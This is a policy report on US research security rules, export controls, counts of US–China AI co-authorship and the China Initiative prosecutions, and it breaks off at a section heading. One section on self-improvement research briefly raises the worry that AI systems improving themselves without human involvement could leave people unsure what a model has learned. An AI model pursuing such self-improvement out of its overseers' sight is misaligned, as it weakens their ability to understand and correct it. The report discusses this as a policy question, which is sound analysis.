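# Research security policy and US–China co-authorship in AI research

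## What research security rules protect, and what self-improvement research is

Research security is policy meant to keep foreign governments from misappropriating or improperly influencing research, especially publicly funded research. In the United States it includes disclosure forms, training courses, limits on foreign talent programs and, more recently, bans on some joint work. China is the country officials most often have in mind. *Research Security Policies*, a November 2026 overview from the Congressional Research Service, describes the aim as keeping the benefits of an open research system while protecting it from outside threats.

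Such a policy is awkward to apply to artificial intelligence because much of the research is published openly, and American and Chinese institutions still publish some of it together. A paper is joint if it has at least one author at a US institution and at least one at a Chinese institution, regardless of citizenship. A paper by an American professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and colleagues at Stanford is therefore joint, while one by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and those same colleagues is not.

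### How a joint paper comes about

Many joint papers start with people who already know each other because one of them once studied or worked in the other's country. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) uses publication records from 2000 to 2020 to compare AI scientists who had moved between the two countries with similar colleagues who had not. Those who had moved from the United States to China were nearly 20 times as likely to work with US-based co-authors afterwards (54.45 percent against 2.78 percent). For scientists who had moved the other way, the ratio was nearly 30 (42.21 percent against 1.46 percent). The two groups were matched on career age, output and citations but not on many other factors, including how many foreign contacts each person had before the move, so the figures are better evidence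 that ties last than of what created them.

Older work on other sciences is consistent with this. *The Role of Chinese-American Scientists in China-US Scientific Collaboration* (2014), a study of nanotechnology, found that most US co-authors of Chinese scientists had earned a first degree in China before doing a doctorate or postdoc in the United States. Many also held guest or adjunct professorships at Chinese universities, and visiting scholars and students created further links. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) found that researchers who had returned to China from the United States continued to publish mainly with American partners.

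In AI, though, most of the Chinese researchers in one well-known sample stayed in the United States. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, followed 100 Chinese researchers who were at US organizations in 2019 and published that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise and politics*, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts 40 as professors at US universities and 41 as company employees. The person who keeps a US–China project going may therefore well work in the United States.

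Companies provide another route by opening laboratories abroad. Microsoft has had a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and its interns and visitors write papers with the company's staff. Microsoft also runs the StarTrack Scholars Program for outside academics.

The published text is only part of what co-authors exchange. Two groups that write a machine-learning paper together usually share code, data and training records, and they see each other's results months before anyone else does. They also learn which settings made training collapse, which data-cleaning steps mattered and which promising ideas failed. Little of this reaches the paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said long ago in its *Deemed Export FAQs* that no way of disclosing sensitive technical information is more effective than working side by side in a laboratory.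 The U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, likewise defines research collaboration to include shared data and software, visiting appointments and the joint supervision of students, as well as co-authorship.

Once a paper is online, a reader in Beijing can read it whether or not a colleague in Beijing helped to write it. A ban on co-authorship can therefore hold back only the know-how, the early access and whatever the researchers chose not to publish, as well as the paper itself if neither side could have written it alone.

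### The American default of openness

For forty years, US policy has started from the presumption that research meant for publication should move freely. The Reagan administration set out this policy on September 21, 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The main concern then was the Soviet bloc. A National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, had found that a lot of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to this.

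The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control of federally funded work, the means of control was classification, and the funding agency had to decide whether to classify the work before making the award.

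The directive rules out restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", an exception that has grown in importance. A president's policy cannot bind Congress, and Congress has repeatedly passed research security provisions. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference*, a running list by the Association of American Universities, includes provisions from at least six of the annual defense authorization acts between fiscal years 2019 and 2026. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* at the time of the directive, described academics' relief but warned that the directive contained a loophole.

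Export-control law makes the same idea binding. The Export Administration Regulations govern goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. One section, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes technology and software that come from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. This rule is called the fundamental research exclusion.

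The exclusion applies only if researchers are free to publish. A sponsor may still review a draft for its own proprietary information or briefly delay the paper to protect a patent. But the exclusion no longer applies if the researchers accept a real restriction on publication or decide to keep the results to themselves. It covers a project's results but not all of its inputs, and it does not cover physical items. A university may need a license to send a foreign partner a controlled pathogen or, in AI research, advanced chips, even if every result will appear in a journal.

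Export law covers showing controlled source code to a Chinese doctoral student in Pittsburgh as well as emailing it to Shanghai. The first is a deemed export, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016) defines as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so it requires a license only if sending the same technology to that country would. The rule does not apply to green-card holders, naturalized citizens or people with refugee or asylum status.

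### One project, outside the rules and inside them

A hypothetical university group is looking for a way to train neural networks with less memory. One of its doctoral students is a Chinese citizen on a student visa, and one co-author works at a university in Shanghai. Because the group plans to publish both its method and its code, and no sponsor can stop it, what it produces is outside the export rules. The student and the co-author can therefore see all of it, including unfinished drafts, without a license.

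Now a chip company offers the group unpublished design data for its next processor, on condition that the group keep the data secret. The exclusion does not cover these data, because they came from outside the group and nobody intends to publish them. If the technology requires a license for China, the professor needs one license before showing the data to the student and another before sending the data to Shanghai. The group's own method can stay outside the rules as long as the group remains free to publish it.

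The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security makes much the same distinction in *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*. It counts university work on salmonella as fundamental research when the results are shared with everyone, but not university work on anthrax with limits on publication.

John Reece Roth, a former University of Tennessee professor, received a four-year prison sentence for sharing restricted data from an Air Force project with a Chinese citizen, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The project concerned plasma technology for the wings of military drones. Roth was convicted under the Arms Export Control Act, a separate law for defense technology, and his case is very different from writing a paper intended to be posted online.

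### Who makes the rules, and what the lists are for

Several parts of the government can bind researchers, but they do not all reach the same people. Funders such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) attach conditions to grants, which a company laboratory with no federal funding can ignore. Export-control agencies can also bind private laboratories, but only when controlled goods, software or technology change hands. Prosecutors do not write rules, but researchers learn from their choice of cases which rules are dangerous to break. Congress can legislate on any of this or order the agencies to act. Presidents can also direct the agencies, as Donald Trump did in January 2021 with a memorandum on protecting government-supported research.

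The Congressional Research Service observes that the current research security framework is based largely on the relationships and behavior of people in federally funded research. Who the partner is matters much more in research security than in export control, which depends mostly on what the information is.

Research security rules apply to partners through government lists of organizations subject to some restriction, called restricted-entity lists. Officials have drawn up more than a dozen of these lists, for quite different reasons.

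| List | Keeper | Original purpose | What a listing did to joint research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department | To keep exports away from weapons programs, and later from other activity against US interests | Required licenses for specified exports; left open fundamental research alone |
| Specially Designated Nationals list | Treasury Department | To enforce financial sanctions | Ruled out nearly all dealings without a license |
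| Section 1260H list | Defense Department | To identify Chinese military companies operating in the United States | Nothing directly |
| Section 1286 list | Defense Department | To identify foreign research institutions that engage in problematic activity | Served as a warning |
| Forced-labor list | Homeland Security Department | To keep goods made with forced labor in Xinjiang out of the country | Nothing directly |

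Only the Treasury list comes close to a general ban. The government blocks the assets of those on it, and Americans generally may not deal with them without a specific license, according to *Program and Events FAQ* (2025), a university compliance guide. The Entity List, which dates from 1997, is much narrower. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025), a company may do joint research with a listed university if the work remains fundamental research and any controlled inputs have the required licenses. But the bureau calls every transaction with a listed organization a red flag. Employees of a listed university are subject to the same license requirements as the university, but its students are not.

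In practice, a listing led to a review. Berkeley Lab's *Export control considerations for entities on BIS Entity List* includes a checklist for staff at the national laboratory to use in determining whether visits, exchanges and guest lectures with listed institutions involve controlled technology. Even the Section 1286 list, which is about research, came with advice. When the Defense Department (the Department of War in official documents since 2025) published the latest version, which lists 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, it urged "strict caution" in dealing with them.

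The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tells its researchers that the lists come from different laws with different purposes, but that federal sponsors may still base extra restrictions on them. The Defense Department and NSF have done so, with bans on funded joint work that are in force or announced. These bans can affect researchers who had nothing to do with the original listing. An Entity List entry covers a university's branches and divisions, so if Commerce lists a university over missile research, its language-model group is listed too.

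### Self-improvement research

Self-improvement research is research on methods by which AI systems generate the training data, code or experiments that improve themselves or their successors.

In a simple case, a model writes its own training problems. It makes up a programming exercise and a test that a correct answer must pass, then attempts the exercise many times. A computer runs each attempt against the test, so no person has to write the problems or mark the answers. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones that passed, and the model goes on to harder exercises.

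Another is an agent that runs AI experiments. An agent is a model that can carry out a long series of steps on a computer. A researcher gives it the code that trains a small model and asks it to lower the error rate. The agent edits the code, starts a training run, reads the result, keeps the change if it helped, and tries something else. If some of those changes also work on a larger model, the agent has helped build its successor.

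Self-improvement research has no clear boundary. A laboratory that uses one model to clean the training data for the next is doing something similar to both examples, and few people would find that alarming. The concern is about what happens when such steps are linked, each building on the last. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this idea in 1965, when he wrote that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could then design even better ones.

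People who want this research restricted tend to have one of two worries, which call for different rules. Some worry about rivalry with China. A technique that speeds up research could improve everything a competitor builds afterwards, while an ordinary technique improves only one product. For this group, it makes sense to control who the partners are. Others worry about losing control of the systems. Each round of improvement without human involvement may leave people less sure what a model has learned, and a flaw in one generation may pass to the next. A ban on joint papers does little about that, because both laboratories can continue the work separately.

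There is also a case for leaving the work open, because outsiders can check a published method and find its faults. Joint work may also be better. AlShebli and colleagues found that US–China AI papers from 2015 to 2018 drew more citations than comparable papers that either country produced without the other, though stronger researchers may also be more likely to find partners abroad.

Both examples of self-improvement research can consist entirely of code, data and results that the researchers intend to publish, which the fundamental research exclusion exempts. The newer rules apply based on grants and lists of institutions, regardless of whether a paper is about self-improving AI. It is therefore unclear how much of this research they can govern, since the funding may be private and the partner may not be on any list.

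## How many AI papers American and Chinese institutions write together

American and Chinese institutions write more AI papers together than the institutions of any other two countries. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) put the total at over 46,000 in ten years, or about 4,600 a year, using data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. Britain and Australia were a distant second and third among China's partners. Digital Science, a research technology company, used a different database and found that China was the strongest collaborator for AI researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union (Ellis, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, 2025).

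The number of joint US–China AI papers rose steadily from the 1990s until at least 2021. Chinese AI research grew faster, so joint papers became a slightly smaller share of China's output after 2017. People can therefore cite accurate figures to argue either that ties are growing or that they are weakening.

### How the counting changes the answer

Suppose the world's AI conferences publish 100 papers one year. Forty have an author at a US institution, 40 have an author at a Chinese one, and 10 have both. Five years later the conferences publish 150 papers. The US number is still 40, the Chinese number has doubled to 80, and 12 papers have both.

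| Measure | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 10 | 12 |
| Share of all papers | 10% | 8% |
| Share of papers with a US author | 25% | 30% |
| Share of papers with a Chinese author | 25% | 15% |
| Joint papers divided by the geometric average of the two countries' papers | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The number of papers that American and Chinese institutions write together has grown by a fifth, but their share of all papers has shrunk by a fifth. China seems to be becoming a more important partner for American institutions, even as the United States matters less to Chinese ones.

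*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 papers published in leading AI conferences and journals from 1990 to 2021. US papers became more likely over time to have Chinese co-authors, but China's rate of collaboration with the United States declined slightly after 2017.

The bottom row shows collaboration intensity. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, explains its version of this measure in The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025). ASPI divides the amount of joint work (C) by the geometric average of the two countries' total outputs (R), or C / √(R_US × R_China). Using the geometric average keeps the larger country from dominating the result.

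Counts also depend on how much credit each country gets for a paper. Under whole counting, a paper counts once for every country with an author on it. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this method, as does Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, which finds that roughly twice as many AI papers had an author in China as in the United States in 2025.

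Fractional counting divides credit for each paper among its authors. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives the example of a paper with four authors at US institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French institution. The United States gets four-sixths of the credit, and China and France get one-sixth each. By this method, China produced nearly 36 percent of the world's AI papers in 2025, up from less than 5 percent in 2000.

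The choice of counting method matters even more for joint work. Hung's example is one joint paper under whole counting. But its six authors form 15 pairs, and only four link the United States with China, so counting pairs would make it about a quarter of a joint paper. If three of the authors worked in each country, nine pairs would link the two countries. Under whole counting, a project that two laboratories shared equally counts the same as a 20-author paper to which one student in Shanghai contributed.

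The two methods can give opposite trends for the same papers. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 top conferences between 2000 and 2024. The share of papers with authors in more than one country rose in most subfields, but the share of author pairs based in different countries mostly peaked in 2010–2014 and then fell. Li and colleagues suspect the fall was mainly due to a decline in academic exchange between China and the United States.

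Larger teams could explain some of the decline, though. In the same data, the average paper on web search and information retrieval grew from about three authors to about five. A team of three with one foreign author has three pairs of co-authors, two of them international. If two domestic authors join, four of the ten pairs are international, so the international share falls from 67 to 40 percent even though the foreign author is still on the team.

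Hung points out that fractional counting does not settle how to classify a researcher with posts in both countries, and that the database OpenAlex may not classify such researchers consistently. If a professor has appointments in Boston and Beijing, all of their papers could count as joint, or none of them.

Company laboratories are just as hard to assign to a country. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes Microsoft Research Asia as a corporate institute based in China and finds that it and Alibaba each published more than 500 papers with universities at leading conferences. If Microsoft's Beijing staff write a paper with colleagues at Tsinghua, it is purely Chinese when counted by the laboratory's location but joint when counted by the parent company's. Neither method is obviously wrong, but with a laboratory that publishes this much, the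 choice could noticeably change the total.

Counting by nationality or origin would give another answer. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) found that 57 percent of the more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors it examined had taken their first degree in China, but only 41 percent worked there. Many papers written entirely in the United States would therefore count as joint if authors were classified by origin. Affiliation is the more useful basis here because research security rules that ban work with listed institutions depend on it, even if much of the public argument is about people.

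ETO's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* draws mainly on English-language sources and misses many papers in Chinese. This probably has little effect on the number of joint papers, since authors in two countries would usually write in English. But the missing papers make China's total output look too small, so joint papers look like a larger share of it than they are.

### The trend in AI

The number of joint AI papers grew about fourfold from 2010 to 2021, according to the 2023 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which Li and colleagues quote. The AI Index reported growth of only 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021, the smallest annual increase since 2010. ETO put that year's growth at about 3 percent.

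Even that small increase was unusual for the time. Japanese government analysts, whose figures ETO cites, found that joint US–China research in all fields fell by 5 percent in 2021, while international research in general rose by 7 percent. Joint AI research grew that year despite political tension, but 3 percent was slow for a booming field.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) tries to estimate how much joint work to expect from two countries the size of the United States and China. Raw counts are a poor guide because they don't account for size. In 2021, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but these were about 5 percent of Italy's international collaborations and almost 15 percent of Tunisia's.

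So they used nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 to build a network of countries for each year, and then shuffled it. In the shuffled versions, each country kept (on average) its number of partner countries and its total number of collaborations, but who worked with whom was otherwise random. They made 500 such networks for every year. For each pair of countries they then calculated

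z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks.

A score above 2 means that two countries work together clearly more than their overall activity would predict. Averaged over 2017 to 2021, the United States had such ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they did not have one with each other. The two had written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008. That number kept rising, but the expected number rose faster, so the gap between them widened from 2000 to 2021.

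Gallo and colleagues conclude that the two countries are holding back from working together. They may be right, but the timing suggests that recent policy is not the only cause, since the gap was already growing in the 2000s, long before the Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018. By the same measure, most of the countries that produce the most AI research have moved apart, including the largest producers within Europe, where there is no comparable rivalry, so some of the US–China gap may reflect a general pattern among large research countries.

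For the years after 2021 the evidence on AI is thinner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, analyzed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases:

- 2000–2009: a network led by Western countries
- 2010–2016: the rise of China as a second center
- 2017–2021: peak collaboration, despite growing political strain
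- 2022–2025: "strategic bifurcation", in which the network splits

On this account, joint work peaked in the years when the US government was prosecuting researchers over their ties to China, and the split came afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also find that the United States has kept much of its structural influence in the network, although China publishes more. They argue that politics and industrial strategy increasingly shape who works with whom. Their data come from Web of Science, which has traditionally covered journals better than conferences, and much machine-learning research appears only at conferences.

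### The leading conferences

At the 13 top conferences that Li and colleagues studied, collaboration between the United States and China made up about 12.4 percent of all international collaboration in 2020–2024. The United States accounted for about 34.6 percent of that international collaboration and China for about 29.8 percent. The two countries were each other's main partner in every subfield except machine learning. Their pairing made up about 8 percent of international collaboration in machine learning and about 15 percent in web search and information retrieval.

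The machine-learning figure matters most for self-improvement research, much of which appears at machine-learning conferences. Li and colleagues also emphasize it most. International collaboration of every kind fell sharply in machine learning in 2020–2024, and they take the low US–China figure as support for their suspicion that worsening relations were responsible. But showing that a drop in US–China work lowered the total would require the US–China share for earlier years as well. It would also require ruling out that machine learning attracted many new authors who work with colleagues at their own institutions.

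A much larger share of AI researchers now work in China. In 2022, 46 percent of the NeurIPS authors in the Carnegie sample worked in the United States and 27 percent in China. By 2025, the US share had fallen to 34 percent and China's had risen to 41 percent. More Chinese researchers are also staying in China. Of those with a first degree from China, 69 percent worked there in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022.

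American researchers have more possible partners in China than they used to, which ought to produce more joint papers. But researchers in China also have more possible partners nearby. If this second effect is stronger, as it may well be, joint papers would become a smaller share of Chinese research even if no government discouraged them.

Sources disagree even on how many papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. KrASIA reports 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, while the Carnegie Endowment counts 5,823 accepted papers, perhaps because it included smaller tracks of the conference. The same number of joint papers would be a tenth larger as a share of KrASIA's total than of Carnegie's.

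Which institution ranks first also depends on the method. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), of the AI World project, took the affiliations on every accepted paper from OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions, and ranked Tsinghua University first, Google second and Peking University third. The Carnegie Endowment, using a sample of about 40 percent of the authors, ranked Peking University first.

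### AI compared with the rest of science

The number of joint US–China papers across all of science has fallen by close to 20 percent, according to *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a November 2025 paper from the Quincy Institute. The institute is a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy and wants scientific cooperation to continue. The paper uses two sources. In the National Science Foundation's 2024 *Science and Engineering Indicators*, joint papers fell 18 percent, from a peak of about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022. Data from the company Clarivate show a similar decline between 2017 and 2024.

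The size of the fall is more certain than when it began. The Japanese analysts, who also used Clarivate data, described the drop in 2021 as the first in 28 years, which is inconsistent with a decline since 2017. ASPI puts the peak in 2019, but only for the 74 technologies it tracks. The Quincy Institute's Clarivate comparison is consistent with any of these dates because it covers only the first and last years.

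Another of the institute's figures, that over 16 percent of China's international papers in 2017 had a US partner, looks doubtful. According to Scientific American, China published about 110,000 international papers in 2018. There were about 55,000 joint US–China papers the year before, which suggests a share of about half. This is only a rough check because the two numbers come from different databases, but ASPI also found that US scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016. By 2025 the share had dropped to slightly more than one in four.

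The Quincy Institute found that between 2017 and 2024, joint papers between the United States and the European Union grew by 21 percent, those with Japan stayed about level and those with India nearly doubled, so the United States was not retreating from foreign collaboration in general.

The growth in China's output explains part of the change in shares, but not a fall in the number of joint papers. Scientific American reports that the proportion of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell 7.2 percentage points from its 2018 peak of 26.6 percent, while total output almost doubled to 759,000 papers in 2023. These figures imply about 147,000 papers with foreign co-authors in 2023, a third more than in 2018. So Chinese scientists wrote more papers with foreigners than before, but not with Americans. The US share of China's papers fell 6.4 points between 2017 and 2023, the largest drop for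 any country in the analysis.

ASPI's count gives more weight to papers on which authors from the two countries make up most of the team. By this measure, the United States still ranks first among China's partners, but the intensity of their collaboration is drifting back towards its 2005 level. ASPI attributes part of this decline to research security policies and notes that the downturn coincided with the China Initiative. A count of papers cannot show how much of the decline the initiative's investigations caused, because it cannot show what researchers would have done without them.

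The Quincy Institute states that US–China co-authorship in AI has declined sharply. Its main evidence is that joint papers on one topic, advanced neural network applications, fell by 53.64 percent over ten years. Joint papers on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by 77.78 percent in the same period, and the institute interprets this as collaboration shrinking in sensitive fields and growing in safer ones.

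A single topic is a weak basis for a claim about AI as a whole. Many researchers have moved from the neural-network applications of ten years ago to large language models, and a database may well file the newer work under other headings. Broader counts from ETO and from Gallo and colleagues show joint AI papers still increasing in 2021, several years after joint papers across all fields began to decline, according to the Quincy Institute. Co-authorship in AI seems to have kept growing for longer than in most of science, though it may have declined since.

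### Whether joint papers have more influence

In a dataset of over 350,000 scientists and 5 million papers, AlShebli and colleagues found that joint AI papers receive extra citations. These may have a cause unrelated to the quality of the work or the researchers. Gallo and colleagues found that American and Chinese AI papers cite each other less than their overall citation numbers would predict, and that this gap has grown. If researchers in each country mostly read and cite people they know, a joint paper has two home audiences instead of one and could collect more citations without being any better.

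If joint papers are better because the teams have complementary skills, a ban would deprive both countries of some good research. If their main advantage is that they reach more readers, a ban would make each country slower to notice what the other is doing. That delay would arguably hurt the United States more now than in 2000, when China produced less than a twentieth of the world's AI papers.

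### Exchange without co-authors

American and Chinese researchers also use each other's models, which requires no contact between them. The developers of an open-weight model publish its parameters, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download, run and adapt it. Llama, from the American company Meta, was for some time the usual choice in research, but Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has now overtaken it.

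Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. A classifier then removed papers that only mentioned a model, leaving 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used one. Most of them used several families of models, often to compare them. Among such papers from the first half of 2026, 64.6 percent used OpenAI's GPT models and 62.1 percent used Qwen. Llama was used in 41.3 percent, down from 58.7 percent in 2024.

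Papers that relied on a single model family give a better idea of what researchers choose when they need just one. Dunivin sorted these papers by where the first and last authors worked and adjusted for date and research field. For papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution, the estimated share using a Chinese open-weight model rose from 2.2 percent in 2023 to 37.1 percent in 2026. For other papers, it rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent.

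Chinese researchers have adopted their own country's open-weight models but still use foreign ones. In 2026, an estimated 15.0 percent of papers with a Chinese affiliation used an open-weight model from outside China, such as Llama, Google's Gemma or the French company Mistral's models. The share was not much higher for papers without a link to China, at 18.5 percent.

The papers without a link to China come from Europe, India and elsewhere as well as the United States, so these figures don't describe the United States alone. Many papers also lack usable information about where their authors work. Dunivin could establish a country for only 39.5 percent of the single-family papers that used Qwen in 2026. The direction of the change is clear enough, but better data could change the exact percentages considerably.

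A researcher who downloads a model gets a working system to take apart and train further, which a published paper usually does not provide. A group in Pittsburgh can use Qwen to generate training problems for its next model, and a group in Hangzhou can do the same with Llama, without either producing a joint paper. Dunivin notes that the download often leaves out the training data and an account of how the developers built the model. Knowing someone who worked on the model still helps in getting those.

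## The China Initiative, the NIH investigations and their end

Before the US government barred researchers from working with particular Chinese institutions, it investigated and prosecuted individual researchers over their ties to China. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the Justice Department's China Initiative on November 1, 2018, saying "Enough is enough" (Lewis, *Criminalizing China*). The same day, a grand jury indicted a Chinese state-owned company and a Taiwanese company on charges of stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American maker of memory chips (VOA, *Justice Department Ramping Up Fight Against Chinese Espionage*, 2018).

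John Demers, the assistant attorney general for national security, led the program with a senior FBI executive and five US attorneys, including the one for Massachusetts, whose office later charged professors at Harvard and MIT. According to Lawfare, Demers said at the launch that China wanted "the fruits of America's brainpower".

The Department of Justice set ten goals for the initiative. Most concerned trade secrets, supply chains, foreign investment and unregistered foreign agents, and had little to do with universities. One was to warn colleges about foreign influence on campus. Another was to develop a strategy on "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for people, such as university researchers, whom China was drawing into transferring technology. None of the ten mentioned grant applications, which became the basis of the initiative's best-known cases.

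### From trade secrets to grant forms

An American professor who runs a second laboratory in Wuhan may pass on a great deal of know-how there, which is usually legal if the work is fundamental research. Prosecutors who wanted to bring a case could ask the simpler question of whether the professor had told the agency funding the American laboratory about the Chinese one. Agencies ask applicants about other jobs and funding partly to avoid paying twice for the same work, or paying for time already promised to another employer.

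Prosecutors mainly used two laws, one against wire fraud and one against false statements. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money by deception using electronic communications, such as an online grant application. The false statements law makes it a crime to lie to the federal government about something material, meaning capable of influencing an official decision. Under either law, prosecutors must show that the researcher meant to deceive and that the deception was material, but not that any secret left the country. Several of the academic cases failed on intent or materiality.

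Prosecutors usually charge actual theft under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which requires them to identify a trade secret and show that the defendant took it or tried to. The maximum penalties are higher if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. Lying on a grant form is a separate offense, and a person can commit either one without the other.

Cases against university researchers had failed before the initiative began. In 2015 prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, with wire fraud, alleging that he had shared information about a device called a pocket heater. They dropped the case after experts explained that the designs Xi had sent to China were for something else. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, say the charges were based on entirely incorrect facts.

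### Counting the cases

The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case or published a full list of them. Its March 2020 information sheet, which Lewis cites, gave 39 "China-related" examples dating back to April 2018, seven months before the initiative's launch.

The fullest count of China Initiative cases is a database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021, based on Justice Department web pages and press releases, court records and interviews. It lists 77 cases with 148 individual defendants, the number that Yu (2024) also uses in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*. Of these defendants, 130 (88 percent) were of Chinese heritage. Forty had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Most of the others still faced charges, and many of them were abroad, beyond the reach of US courts. Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act.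 The share of new cases about researchers' disclosures rose from zero in 2018 to about half in 2020.

These figures date from shortly before the program ended, so they leave out some important later results. They also depend on which cases the department chose to label as part of the program. After the magazine sent its questions, the department removed 39 defendants from its web page.

A program aimed at China will probably charge many people with Chinese backgrounds, so the 88 percent figure can't show by itself that prosecutors were biased. Studies of the Economic Espionage Act cover a longer period, and that law applies to thieves of any origin. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018) sorted defendants by name, since the court database does not generally record race. The share with Chinese names rose from 17 percent between 1997 and 2009 to 52 percent after 2009. *Racial Profiling under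 the Economic Espionage Act*, from SCCEI, a Stanford University center on China's economy, describes a later dataset of 384 individual defendants from 1996 to 2021, in which the trend accelerated under the first Trump administration.

So the rise began about a decade before the China Initiative. Kim (2021) calls the pattern a "New Red Scare" in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, a white paper for the Chinese American organization Committee of 100. A real increase in theft on China's behalf could also have produced the pattern. The Justice Department said in 2020 that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Defendants' names can't show which explanation is right, and they don't distinguish Chinese citizens from Americans of Chinese descent. Cases that collapsed are better evidence of whether prosecutors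 were charging people too readily.

### Four professors

Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, was accused of not sufficiently disclosing ties to China in grant applications. He was indicted for wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement to a federal agent. The court dismissed all the charges on January 20, 2022, at the government's request. According to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*, prosecutors admitted they could no longer meet their burden of proof. An official at the Energy Department, which had funded Chen, had told them that its forms did not require the disclosures and that making them would not have affected the grant. If so, the omissions were not material. Chen later said it was heartbreaking to be "treated like a spy".

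Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, also held a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. NASA funded Hu's research. Since 2011, a spending restriction called the Wolf Amendment has barred the agency from bilateral work with China without special approval. Prosecutors argued that Hu had hidden the Beijing post to get around this restriction, and charged Hu with wire fraud and making false statements. The first trial ended with a deadlocked jury. The judge then acquitted Hu of all charges, on September 9, 2021 according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The judge concluded that no rational jury could have found that Hu intended to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university had fired Hu and later offered the job back.

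Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese heritage, had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology that offered up to $50,000 a month. The contract was part of the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government program to recruit scientists from abroad. Lieber denied taking part in the program when asked by Defense Department investigators and, through Harvard, by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In December 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account. He was sentenced to two days in prison, which he had already served, six months of home confinement and a fine. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

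Franklin Tao's case took the longest and did the most to clarify the law. Prosecutors said that Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, had concealed a job at Fuzhou University. A jury convicted Tao on four counts in April 2022, after the initiative had ended. The trial judge threw out the three wire fraud convictions for lack of evidence that Tao had schemed to get money from anyone. In July 2024 a federal appeals court reversed the fourth conviction, which was for a false statement on the university's conflict-of-interest form. The court held that prosecutors had not shown the statement could have influenced any funding decision by the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation.

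The ruling binds federal courts in only six states. Lying about a Chinese job can still be a crime there, but the government has to connect the lie to a decision that an agency actually had to make. Lieber's case involved direct questions, denials and unreported income, which are easier to prove than what a professor was thinking when filling in an ambiguous form. None of the four was charged with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

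### The NIH letters

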